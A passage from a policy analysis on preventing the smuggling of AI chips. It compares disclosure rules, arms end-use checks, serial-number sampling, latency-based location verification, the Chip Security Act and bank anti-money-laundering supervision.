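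A different estimate suggests that costs were high at first. The House letter cites a 2015 press report's figures of $709 million and six million staff hours. The $709 million works out to about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, which is within the $429,000 to $657,000 that the SEC expected for setting up. The SEC expected later years to cost $34,000 to $101,000.

To study trade, Moreau-Kastler compared exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten with exports of other minerals between 2006 and 2017, both from Congo and its neighbours and from the rest of the world. A worldwide slump in tin, or a general crisis in Congo, should not distort the comparison. Exports of the three regulated minerals to most countries fell 76.5 percent below the level she would otherwise have expected. She left out gold because its trade data were poor.

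The 76.5 percent drop excludes the region's exports to "legal havens", the quarter of countries whose laws make it easiest to hide who is trading what. Shipments to these havens held up much better, and the havens in turn sold more to countries where American companies' metal suppliers were located. Moreau-Kastler calculates that this detour accounts for 18 percent of the drop, while the earlier policy note with Varaschin put it at 24 percent. Across all destinations, the estimated fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

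Much of the diverted trade went to Switzerland, Luxembourg and Malaysia, which have metal-processing industries where blending hides an ore's origin. Imports fell in Hong Kong and Dubai, which are better known as trading hubs.

### The boycott nobody ordered

The region's combined exports of the three minerals, by volume, were down to about 60 percent of their 2009 level in 2011, three years before companies' first reports were due in 2014. They recovered only by 2017.

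Companies could foresee the rule's burdens and avoid them by buying elsewhere. A company that bought from Australia or Brazil could finish with a short form, while one that bought from a well-run Congolese mine faced an investigation, a longer report and perhaps a campaign against it. Some companies told their suppliers to avoid the region. Critics call this a de facto boycott, and in 2015 Rwanda's mining minister told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

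American companies were not the only cause. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, starting two months after the law passed. That ban must explain part of the early drop, and Moreau-Kastler's comparison can't fully separate out its effect, because the minerals she compared against mostly came from elsewhere. But the fall continued for years after the ban ended.

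Local prices for the three minerals fell by about 16 percent, according to Moreau-Kastler, so honest miners lost income along with the armed groups. GAO cites research by Jeffrey Bloem (2023), who found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that inspectors visited. Some who lost their jobs may have joined militias.

The clearest evidence of harm to families comes from *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), by Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea. They used household surveys to compare infant deaths near the regulated mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimate that the boycott raised the probability of infant death near those mines by at least 143 percent, possibly because mothers could afford less health care. The surveys were not designed to compare mining areas, so the direction of the effect is more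 reliable than its size.

### Did it reduce violence?

GAO found no evidence that the conflict-minerals disclosure rule reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared the areas that the rule was most likely to affect with other parts of the region, month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between places, events that affected the whole region in a given month, mineral prices and rainfall. Violence didn't fall in the affected areas, and it spread in those with small gold mines. In the average area of that kind, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent over its earlier level.

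Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American rule doesn't apply. Armed groups that lost income from tin and tantalum could therefore fight over gold instead. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found that battles shifted towards gold areas and that looting of civilians increased in the short term. Armed groups that had taxed a working mine for years may have had more reason to rob the people nearby once it closed.

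Some results are more favourable. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though more likely around gold mines. Bloem, by contrast, found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo up to 2016. The results may differ partly because of the starting dates used. Measuring the law's effect from 2010 includes the worst of the boycott, whereas measuring it from 2014 compares the filing years with a period when the boycott had already done much of its damage.

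The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and there is reason to be cautious about its findings because the areas GAO treated as most affected included those under the 2010 mining ban. The rebel group M23 also later fought in some of the same provinces, for reasons that had little to do with American filings. Experts told GAO that nobody should expect a disclosure rule to end a war with so many causes. The studies agree most about gold, the metal the rule controlled least. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) cites GAO's findings to argue for ending the rule.

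### What chip companies publish now

Chip companies already publish sales by country, but the figures can be misleading about where the chips are. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, 18 percent of the total, to Singapore because customers received their invoices there. Nvidia added that shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed there went to other places, which Nvidia didn't name in the report.

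American accounting rules let a company choose how to assign sales to countries, as long as it explains its choice. The same report listed three direct customers that each accounted for more than a tenth of revenue, but called them only A, B and C. Nvidia names many of its approved partners on its website but doesn't say how many restricted chips each one handles.

A table of sales by shipping address would be an improvement, but it would not show diversion after delivery. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to a company in Southeast Asia before they went to China, so an accurate table would have listed them under Southeast Asia.

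### The investors' suit against Supermicro

Shareholders may force chip companies to disclose more than any current rule does. On 25 March 2026, about a week after prosecutors announced charges against Supermicro's co-founder, an investor filed a proposed class action against the company in California. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), the complaint alleges that Supermicro misled investors by not telling them that a significant portion of its server sales to Chinese companies broke export rules and that its compliance programme had material weaknesses.

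A complaint doesn't settle whether investors can sue over hidden export failures as securities fraud, although Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that advises companies on export compliance, concludes that they now can. The investors would still have to show that Supermicro made a misleading statement, did so knowingly or recklessly, and lost them money as a result. If the three accused men deceived the company, as Supermicro says, it will be harder to prove that the company knowingly deceived investors.

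Suits like this can also discourage companies from publishing more. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it made a statement misleading. A chip company that publishes a detailed account of its vetting therefore gives investors more statements to challenge than one that says only that it follows the law. Only a compulsory report would put careful and careless companies in the same position. Even then, the requirement would apply to Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro, which all file with the SEC, but not to a private reseller in Malaysia.

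### What a report on chips could contain

The most useful figure would be the number of chips delivered to each country, which outsiders could compare with the electricity available to run them. Suppose sellers reported delivering 200,000 B200 chips to one country, in 25,000 servers. At full load, each server would draw about 14 kilowatts, so together they would need 350 megawatts before cooling. Even at an average of 10 kilowatts each, they would need 250 megawatts. If researchers could find data centres with only 150 megawatts to spare, at least 10,000 of the servers would have to be idle, in storage or in another country.

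BIS could do this calculation itself, but it has few analysts, and researchers outside government have already done similar work with poorer data. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records but had to use the value of all servers, whether or not they contained restricted chips. Counts of the restricted chips would have made the result much stronger.

Publishing the names of distributors would also let a server maker check whether a reseller's claimed supplier was genuine, and a journalist who found chips in the wrong place would know which firms to ask. It would not stop an authorised distributor from selling to a front company.

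Figures on failed vetting are harder to interpret. If one seller refused 40 orders last year and another refused two, the first may have checked more carefully or may attract more smugglers. Publishing only the number of refusals could also lead a company to ask fewer questions so that it has fewer failures to report. The number would be easier to interpret if companies also published the number of large orders, customer visits and independent checks.

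Under the minerals rule, companies had to do extra work if their metal came from a particular region, so they avoided the region. If chip sellers similarly had to publish a long report only on sales to Malaysia or Thailand, some would stop serving honest data centres there, and smugglers would move to countries that needed no report. Requiring the same short table for every country would give sellers less reason to drop customers in particular countries.

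### Who would apply the pressure

Requiring electronics companies to publish what they found worked partly because they sell to the public, and a phone maker doesn't want customers to associate its brand with a massacre. Nvidia sells its AI chips mainly to cloud companies and laboratories, so a consumer boycott seems unlikely. Those buyers care more about getting their own orders than about where other buyers' chips end up.

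Pressure from Congress, investors and the press is more promising. Nvidia announced its new compliance posts and board committee after months of reporting on Megaspeed, although it was also under pressure from government investigations. With regularly published figures, senators could ask, without waiting for a leak or an indictment, why deliveries to a small country had tripled. The figures would also make it harder for BIS to ignore a problem, which confidential reports cannot do.

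A requirement to publish numbers would probably be safer in court than the requirement that judges struck down in the minerals case. The judges objected to making a company pass a kind of moral judgement on its own goods, but they left most of the rule's factual reporting in place. Congress should therefore not require chip companies to state whether their products are "diversion-free", which few sellers could honestly claim anyway.

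### Trade secrets and help to smugglers

Companies would object that competitors could learn their customers' plans from the figures. An annual total for a large market reveals little, but if one cloud company buys nearly all the chips sold in a small country, the country's total is close to the size of that company's order. Statistics offices deal with this problem by leaving out or combining figures that rest on only a few firms, and chip sellers could do the same while giving BIS the full numbers. Publishing the figures six months late would also make them less useful to competitors while keeping them useful to researchers.

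Smugglers could also learn from what companies publish. A list of distributors would show them which firms to approach, though they can already find many of the names. A description of why each order failed would help them much more, because it would show which forged documents a seller had spotted. If the Malaysian shell company had failed because a landlord denied renting it space, its organisers would know to find a landlord willing to confirm the lease.

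Publishing the names of refused buyers would be even worse. It would warn guilty buyers before investigators could act, and it would harm honest companies. In the earlier illustration, most of the orders sellers flagged came from honest customers. Those companies might lose other suppliers over a suspicion that a phone call could have cleared up, and some would sue.

Confidential reports to BIS avoid most of these problems and can contain much more detail, such as a buyer's name or a list of serial numbers, which investigators could use immediately but the public could do little with. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to report credible information about possible diversion, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal. But outsiders would not know if BIS received the reports and did nothing.

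Chip sellers could divide the information between the two audiences, much as European metal importers do:

| Subject | Published once a year | Sent to BIS in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Number of chips by model and country | Buyer, address and serial numbers for each delivery |
| Distributors | Names of those allowed to sell restricted chips | Each one's sales, and the results of its audits |
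| Vetting | Large orders received and refused, and sites visited | Refused buyers and the reasons |
| Missing chips | Number that auditors could not find | Serial numbers and last known location |

The confidential file would also make the public one harder to falsify, since BIS could add up the individual deliveries and compare them with the published total. An independent audit of both files should be compulsory, because almost every company skipped the minerals rule's audit once it became optional. The auditor would need the server makers' records as well as Nvidia's, or the published total could repeat errors like Nvidia's undercount of its partners' sales to Megaspeed.

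## End-use promises and checks after delivery

Even an accurate count of deliveries shows only where chips first arrived. The Malaysian shell company's 2,400 H100s reached Malaysia but left for China some weeks later. Arms exporters have the same problem with rifles and missiles, so they make buyers promise not to pass the weapons on, and sometimes visit to check whether the weapons are still there.

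### What an arms buyer signs

An end-user certificate for weapons usually names the seller, the buyer and the final user, lists the goods, and states what the user will do with them. The user promises not to resell the weapons or give them away without the exporting government's consent. For major weapons, the American version is a State Department form called a Nontransfer and Use Certificate. Both the final user and the company taking delivery sign it. If the final user is a private company, the State Department can require that company's government to sign too.

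An end-use promise signed by a government is more reliable than one signed by a company. Officials in the exporting country can ask the relevant ministry whether the signature is genuine, and a government that breaks its promise risks losing spare parts and future deliveries. A shell company risks very little, because its owners can easily replace it.

The promise not to retransfer can bind a buyer for decades. In 2022 Germany wanted to give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Germany already owned it, but asked Switzerland for consent and didn't send the ammunition when Switzerland refused.

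Other governments have signed the promise and then ignored it. Burkina Faso issued an end-user certificate for 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons flown there in 1999. UN investigators found that the weapons soon went on to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo.

Some exporting countries also ask for proof of delivery, such as a customs document from the importing country. This catches a shipment that never arrives, but it wouldn't have helped with the 2,400 H100s, because the seller would have received a genuine Malaysian document.

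### What a chip buyer signs

A chip buyer's certificate contains much the same promises, but usually only the buyer signs it. Tommy Shad English allegedly signed one for each of his two Thai customers, and no Thai official had to confirm anything. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists this reliance on paperwork that smugglers can falsify as one of the main weaknesses of the American controls.

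American law partly makes up for the lack of a government in these sales, because the ban on re-exporting restricted chips to China applies even if the buyer made no promise. But a buyer in a country that needs no licence can generally resell the chips to another local company without asking BIS. A retransfer clause like the one for arms would require the buyer to ask first, so BIS or the seller could vet the new owner.

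BIS has some experience with government certificates. For many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, it requires a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also allowed two companies with close ties to their governments, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

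Asking Malaysia's government to countersign every order would be harder, since it may not want to answer for a private company's conduct under another country's law. But since July 2025 it has required companies to get a permit before they export or tranship powerful American AI chips, and to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Smugglers who declare servers as electric components will ignore these requirements, but Malaysia can now prosecute them under its own law.

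For large orders, a workable compromise would be to ask the host government to confirm only that the buyer exists, that the site has the claimed electricity supply, and that American inspectors may visit. Permission to inspect matters most, because the other promises are hard to check without it.

### Blue Lantern

The State Department checks commercial arms sales through a programme called Blue Lantern. All exports under the department's arms rules are subject to the programme, according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*. But GAO's review *Export Controls* reports that in fiscal 2021 the department started checks on only 281 of the 19,125 licences and other authorisations it handled, or about 1.5 percent.

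Officials choose cases in three ways. Analysts look for warning signs in applications, such as a product unusual for that customer or an odd shipping route. Licensing officers and other agencies refer cases that worry them. The department compares the names on applications with a watch list of companies and people.

The department then sends questions to the American embassy in the buyer's country. Embassy staff may write to the host government or the company, and the department recommends a site visit, especially if it has not dealt with the company before. Before a licence is approved, staff check whether the buyer is real and ordered the goods. After delivery, they check whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as the licence requires.

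*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the latest results. In fiscal 2025 the department started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases, 27 percent of them as unfavourable. In fiscal 2024 it closed 341 cases, 123 of them (36 percent) as unfavourable, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

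Officials pick the cases that look suspicious, so the share of unfavourable results depends on how they choose cases as well as on how buyers behave. This casts doubt on the law firm's headline, which presents the drop as an improvement in compliance. For the same reason, the share does not mean that a quarter of American arms exports go astray.

Unfavourable results are often unrelated to diversion. In 2025, refusal to cooperate was a cause 55 times. Officials couldn't confirm the order or its receipt 20 times, or that the foreign company existed 9 times. In 2024, only four cases involved an unauthorised re-export or retransfer.

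A similar programme for chips would do the most good before delivery. If an embassy can't find an arms buyer before delivery, the State Department can deny the licence and no weapon leaves the country. After delivery, it can revoke the licence, put the buyer on the watch list or refer the case to investigators, but it may never recover the weapon.

### Counting by serial number

The Pentagon monitors weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. For the most sensitive ones, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, it uses "enhanced end-use monitoring". DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, requires inspectors to check the recipient's storage sites and take inventory by serial number. They therefore have to find each missile on the list, not just confirm that the total is about right.

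The war in Ukraine showed how quickly these checks can fall behind. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive weapons given to Ukraine, or 59 percent by value. The U.S. embassy had few inspectors, and they couldn't safely visit units at the front. The inspector general did not investigate whether any of the weapons had been stolen, but with the records out of date, the Pentagon could not have shown that none had been.

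Chips should be much easier to count than weapons because they are not fired in combat and they sit in racks in buildings that need a large electricity supply. If inspectors fell as far behind in Malaysia as they did in Ukraine, war would not explain the delay.

Some European countries make their own visits. Switzerland began requiring a right of inspection for some sales in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades turned up in Syria. Switzerland had sold the grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which had passed some to Jordan despite promising not to re-export them. In 2018 Swiss inspectors in Lebanon could account for only 9 of the 40 guns they had come to see, and Switzerland stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon. Germany began a trial of such visits in 2015 and made its first, to India, in 2017.

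Both countries include a right to visit in the buyer's certificate, so the buyer accepts it before the sale. They check only a small number of deliveries, but the Lebanese case shows that even a small exporter can find missing weapons and impose consequences. Chip sellers could use the same clause, which would bind a private company more directly than a diplomatic request to its government would.

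### How BIS checks

BIS runs its own end-use checks on controlled goods, from chips to firearms. It reported more than 1,500 in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, but that total doesn't show how many involved AI chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review of firearms exports, counted 11 export control officer posts abroad in October 2024. Grunewald and Fist count six of them as covering East, South and Southeast Asia.

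Where BIS has no officer, it sends special agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time. The agents must arrange their trips weeks ahead and generally travel only between May and September, after Congress has approved the year's funding. If neither an officer nor a team is available, BIS asks diplomats to do the check, some of whom work for a Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports. GAO warned that a diplomat from that agency might introduce a seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect it.

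For firearms in fiscal 2021 to 2023, officers did 55 percent of the checks, visiting agents 38 percent and diplomats 7 percent. Officers probably do a larger share of the checks on chips, because BIS has officers in Asia. But when GAO reviewed the programme, the officers' handbook and standard instructions dated from 2016, six years before the AI chip controls, and some officers didn't know the instructions existed.

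A check also covers only the company BIS chooses to visit. If the company is a freight company, the inspector may confirm that it forwarded the goods properly without finding out where they ended up.

BIS closes a check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Unverified means BIS couldn't establish whether the company was legitimate. Since October 2022, BIS has had a timetable for cases where a foreign government prevents a check. After 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Sellers then can't use licence exceptions to supply the company, and they need a signed statement from it even for many ordinary goods. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

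The timetable partly worked. China had been blocking most checks, and after BIS announced the policy, Chinese officials allowed enough of them for BIS to remove some companies from the Unverified List that December. But 120 days is a long time for AI chips, given how quickly servers allegedly went to China in the Supermicro case. For large chip orders, BIS could suspend further deliveries on the day a buyer refuses a visit and decide later what to do about the buyer.

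Nvidia also visits customers' sites. It said in November 2026 that it would continue to verify shipments there, but did not say how many sites it visits or how many chips it fails to find.

### What sixty serial numbers can show

An inspector doesn't need to look at every server, and the arithmetic is the same as for sampling a smelter's purchases. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 servers, and 5 percent are missing. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

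1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share missing and n the number of servers checked. The size of the data centre hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 servers are almost as informative for a site with 10,000 as for one with 1,000.

| Share of servers missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
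|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

If all 60 sampled servers are there, the inspector can be fairly confident that no more than about 5 percent of the total are missing. At a site with 1,000 servers of eight B200s each, up to 50 servers, or 400 chips, could still be missing. Two inspectors, each taking ten minutes per server, could check 60 in five hours and all 1,000 in about two working weeks. A sensible inspector would start with the sample and count everything if even one server was missing without a good explanation.

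The arithmetic holds only if the operator can't influence what the inspector sees. With two weeks' notice of a visit, an operator can borrow servers from another site or bring back some it has rented out. An operator with two half-empty data centres could show the same servers at both. The inspector also has to choose the serial numbers from the manufacturer's records, because an operator that supplies the list can leave out the servers it has sold.

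Substitute hardware is worse. Suppose the operator has replaced every missing server with a replica, and an inspector who looks at a replica recognises it only one time in ten. The chance of finding a problem among 60 servers falls from 95 percent to

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26

Even 26 percent is too high, because the formula treats each replica as a separate chance to notice the deception. If one replica has a convincing case and label, the rest probably do too. In the Supermicro case, inspectors allegedly saw a warehouse full of replicas, so a larger sample would only have included more of them.

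The remedy is to verify the identity of the chips in the server. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each contain a secret key that the company can use to do this. An inspector could choose a server, have the operator switch it on, and send each chip a random number to sign with its key. A replica couldn't produce the signature, and a borrowed server would produce the wrong one. The test requires a working power supply, so an operator that keeps its servers in a warehouse would have to move them to one or explain why it hadn't.

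Surprise inspections are hard to arrange because American officials need the host government's permission to inspect a site, and the request may alert the operator. A sales contract could instead let an independent auditor visit on a day's notice and inspect all of the buyer's sites on the same day.

### Finding a chip from a distance

A rifle can't report where it is, but a chip in a data centre can respond to a message. Location verification uses the time it takes to do so. A trusted computer in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the landmark can calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from it:

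greatest distance = 200 km × (response time − signing time) ÷ 2

with times in milliseconds. Division by two is necessary because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Johor, just across the strait, after 4 milliseconds, of which the chip needed 2 to sign. The chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, plus the signing time.

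The method works because an operator can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. After a slow answer, someone should repeat the test, try another landmark, and visit the site if the answers stay slow.

The weakest part is the key, because if a smuggler could copy it out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The verifier also has to allow for the time the chip takes to sign its answer, and if it allows too much, it will underestimate the distance. A chip with no internet connection can't answer at all, and some honest operators might keep their chips offline for security.

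A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Johor that pass every test. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to solve this problem. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* strongly supports location checks but says officials must combine them with information about owners, managers and cloud access. Its author, Kit Conklin, also works for Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain risk services.

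Within those limits, the results could be very useful. Grunewald and Fist point out that the results would show which chips had disappeared and which exporters and buyers had handled them, and would give a better estimate of the total than surveys of journalism can. In 2025 they suggested that BIS make export licences conditional on foreign owners periodically proving that their chips were not in China. Because the November rule requires licences for five more countries, BIS can now impose this condition on many more of the buyers it worries about.

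### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which began in 2025 as optional software for customers who wanted to monitor the health of their chips. It collects routine data on how servers are running and uses communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

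On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia had apparently started with its closest partners, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed an earlier report that cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

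So Nvidia now requires these customers to use the software, but the law does not. Nvidia stated no deadline or penalty for refusing. It could enforce the requirement by withholding new chips and technical support, but a company that has already sold its chips to China may not need either.

The requirement exempts American neoclouds, although the companies in two of the smuggling cases, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, were American. It also covers only cloud companies, so a smuggler could avoid the software by describing itself as a manufacturer or a research institute. In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company said it was buying servers for its own use.

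Coverage is also still low. The software runs on more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia could raise coverage quickly by requiring the software for every large order outside the United States, whatever the buyer's business.

The customer has to install the software and keep it running, so its value depends on what Nvidia does when a chip stops reporting. If Nvidia's sales records show that a site should have 8,000 chips and only 6,000 report, someone should ask about the other 2,000 within days. Those chips may be in boxes or under repair, but a smuggler won't leave a chip reporting from Shenzhen, so missing reports are probably the most important thing the software can detect.

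### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give checks like these a legal basis. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version at length and compares its deadlines with those in the original bill.

The act would give the Commerce Department a year from the day it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law.

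The definition is much broader than the name, which suggests something inside the chip. It includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by companies, and location signals from the chip. The department would decide which to require. Location signals would be a real change, but company statements might be little better than the certificates buyers already sign.

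Another part of the act could matter more. The department would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Signs of tampering would also have to be reported. The rule would make a lack of information reportable, whereas the knowledge standard lets a seller ignore it until a red flag appears.

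The act would also have the department study stronger mechanisms and would let it require them later. The committee's version gives the department more time and more choice than the original did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Set up reporting of possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
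| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the act became law this month, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and a stronger one as late as December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, blames pressure from industry for the delays and wants the department to move well ahead of the deadlines. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so operators could move evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but the department could fix this in its own rules by requiring audits at short notice. The act would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every covered chip's location and end user, which inspectors would need to choose serial numbers independently.

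The act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. In November, senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills, Newsroom America reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three chip bills and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

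The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the three measures. The most prominent is the AI Overwatch Act, which would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests the president may have to bargain over the measures. But negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December, and they could still change the deadlines or the list of permitted mechanisms.

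### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". This rests on Foster's word, because the representatives never put it in writing and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it.

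Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that location checks are feasible, since it already covers 100,000 chips and uses delays to estimate location. It is still fairly untested against people who want to deceive it, because customers installed it by choice. Before relying on the method, the department could hire a team to try to fake a chip's location.

The security objection is that anything that lets an outsider contact a chip may also let an attacker in. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that secret access routes and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would create dangerous weaknesses in computers that hospitals and banks depend on. That argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against a location check, which needs only a signed answer to a random number and gives nobody control over the chip. Conklin makes a similar point and says the methods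 don't require watching what a customer does. Any extra software can still have flaws, so buyers should be able to have independent experts examine the code.

Customers may distrust the chips even if the code is safe. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers elsewhere might wonder what else an American company can see, and some might choose a Chinese supplier. One way to reduce this distrust is to collect less data. A location check would reveal only roughly where a chip is, whereas the telemetry in Fleet Intelligence can also show how heavily a customer uses its chips, which a competitor would like to know. An independent body could run the landmarks and tell BIS and Nvidia only which chips had failed the check.

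Cost, reliability and the effect on foreign sales were among the main objections to earlier proposals for built-in location limits, according to Conklin. Kozlowskyj expects cost to come up again. The cost to buyers and sellers looks manageable, because the chips can already sign messages, Nvidia gives its software away, and a few dozen landmarks could cover the countries that matter most.

BIS would face a larger cost. Suppose a million chips abroad are supposed to report every day and one in 1,000 fails to do so for an innocent reason, such as a network fault. That makes 1,000 failures a day, or 125 servers if all eight chips in a server fail together. Most would resolve by the next day, and sellers could deal with many of the others. But BIS would still need people to investigate the servers that still weren't reporting. Conklin presents the act as a way to avoid a surge of staff to Southeast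 Asia, but also wants Congress to fund dedicated staff to follow up on suspicious results.

Location checks would also do little about the chips already in China. The act would apply when companies export or transfer chips after the requirement begins, and smugglers have no reason to install an update on the hundreds of thousands of chips they have already moved. If the requirement starts in December 2027, they could smuggle in chips for another year before then.

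## Supervisors, penalties and rewards

A seller can lose an order by doing a location check or calling a buyer's landlord. Whether sellers do these checks properly depends largely on what happens if they don't. A bank that neglects its customer checks can expect an examiner to notice and a regulator to act, even if nobody proves that a criminal used the bank. Nobody routinely examines chip sellers, and they seldom get into trouble unless someone finds diverted chips and can show what the seller knew.

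### What a bank must have in place

In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and in 2001 it made the programmes compulsory. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the rules, lists the four parts the law requires: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Customer checks are often called the fifth part.

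Regulators can hold the compliance officer responsible. FinCEN accused Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, of failing to cut off outlets that fraudsters used. In 2017 he paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. The testers can be outside auditors or the bank's own staff, but they can't run the programme or report to the compliance officer.

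Government examiners check all of this. Federal law generally requires a full examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. Examiners read a sample of customer files to see whether staff followed the bank's own procedures. They can privately tell the bank to fix a weakness long before anyone considers a fine.

A bank breaks the law by having a weak anti-money-laundering programme, even if no one laundered money through it. FinCEN's large fines require a "wilful" violation, but in civil cases that includes recklessness. Under a similar rule for chips, a seller that shipped hundreds of servers to new companies without confirming their leases would be liable even if none of the servers was diverted. BIS would have to show how the seller vetted its customers in general, which is much easier than showing what it knew about a particular customer.

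### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's executives had kept the programme's budget flat for years while profits and risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, so it could not tell whether that money was clean, though most of it presumably was.

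Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One network gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep processing its cash deposits. Five employees helped a second network by issuing dozens of cards, which launderers used to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia. The bank also let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

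The penalties totaled $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Westfair Online, FinCEN's $1.3 billion share was its largest penalty ever against a bank, and FinCEN also required an independent monitor for four years. The Justice Department required a monitor for three years.

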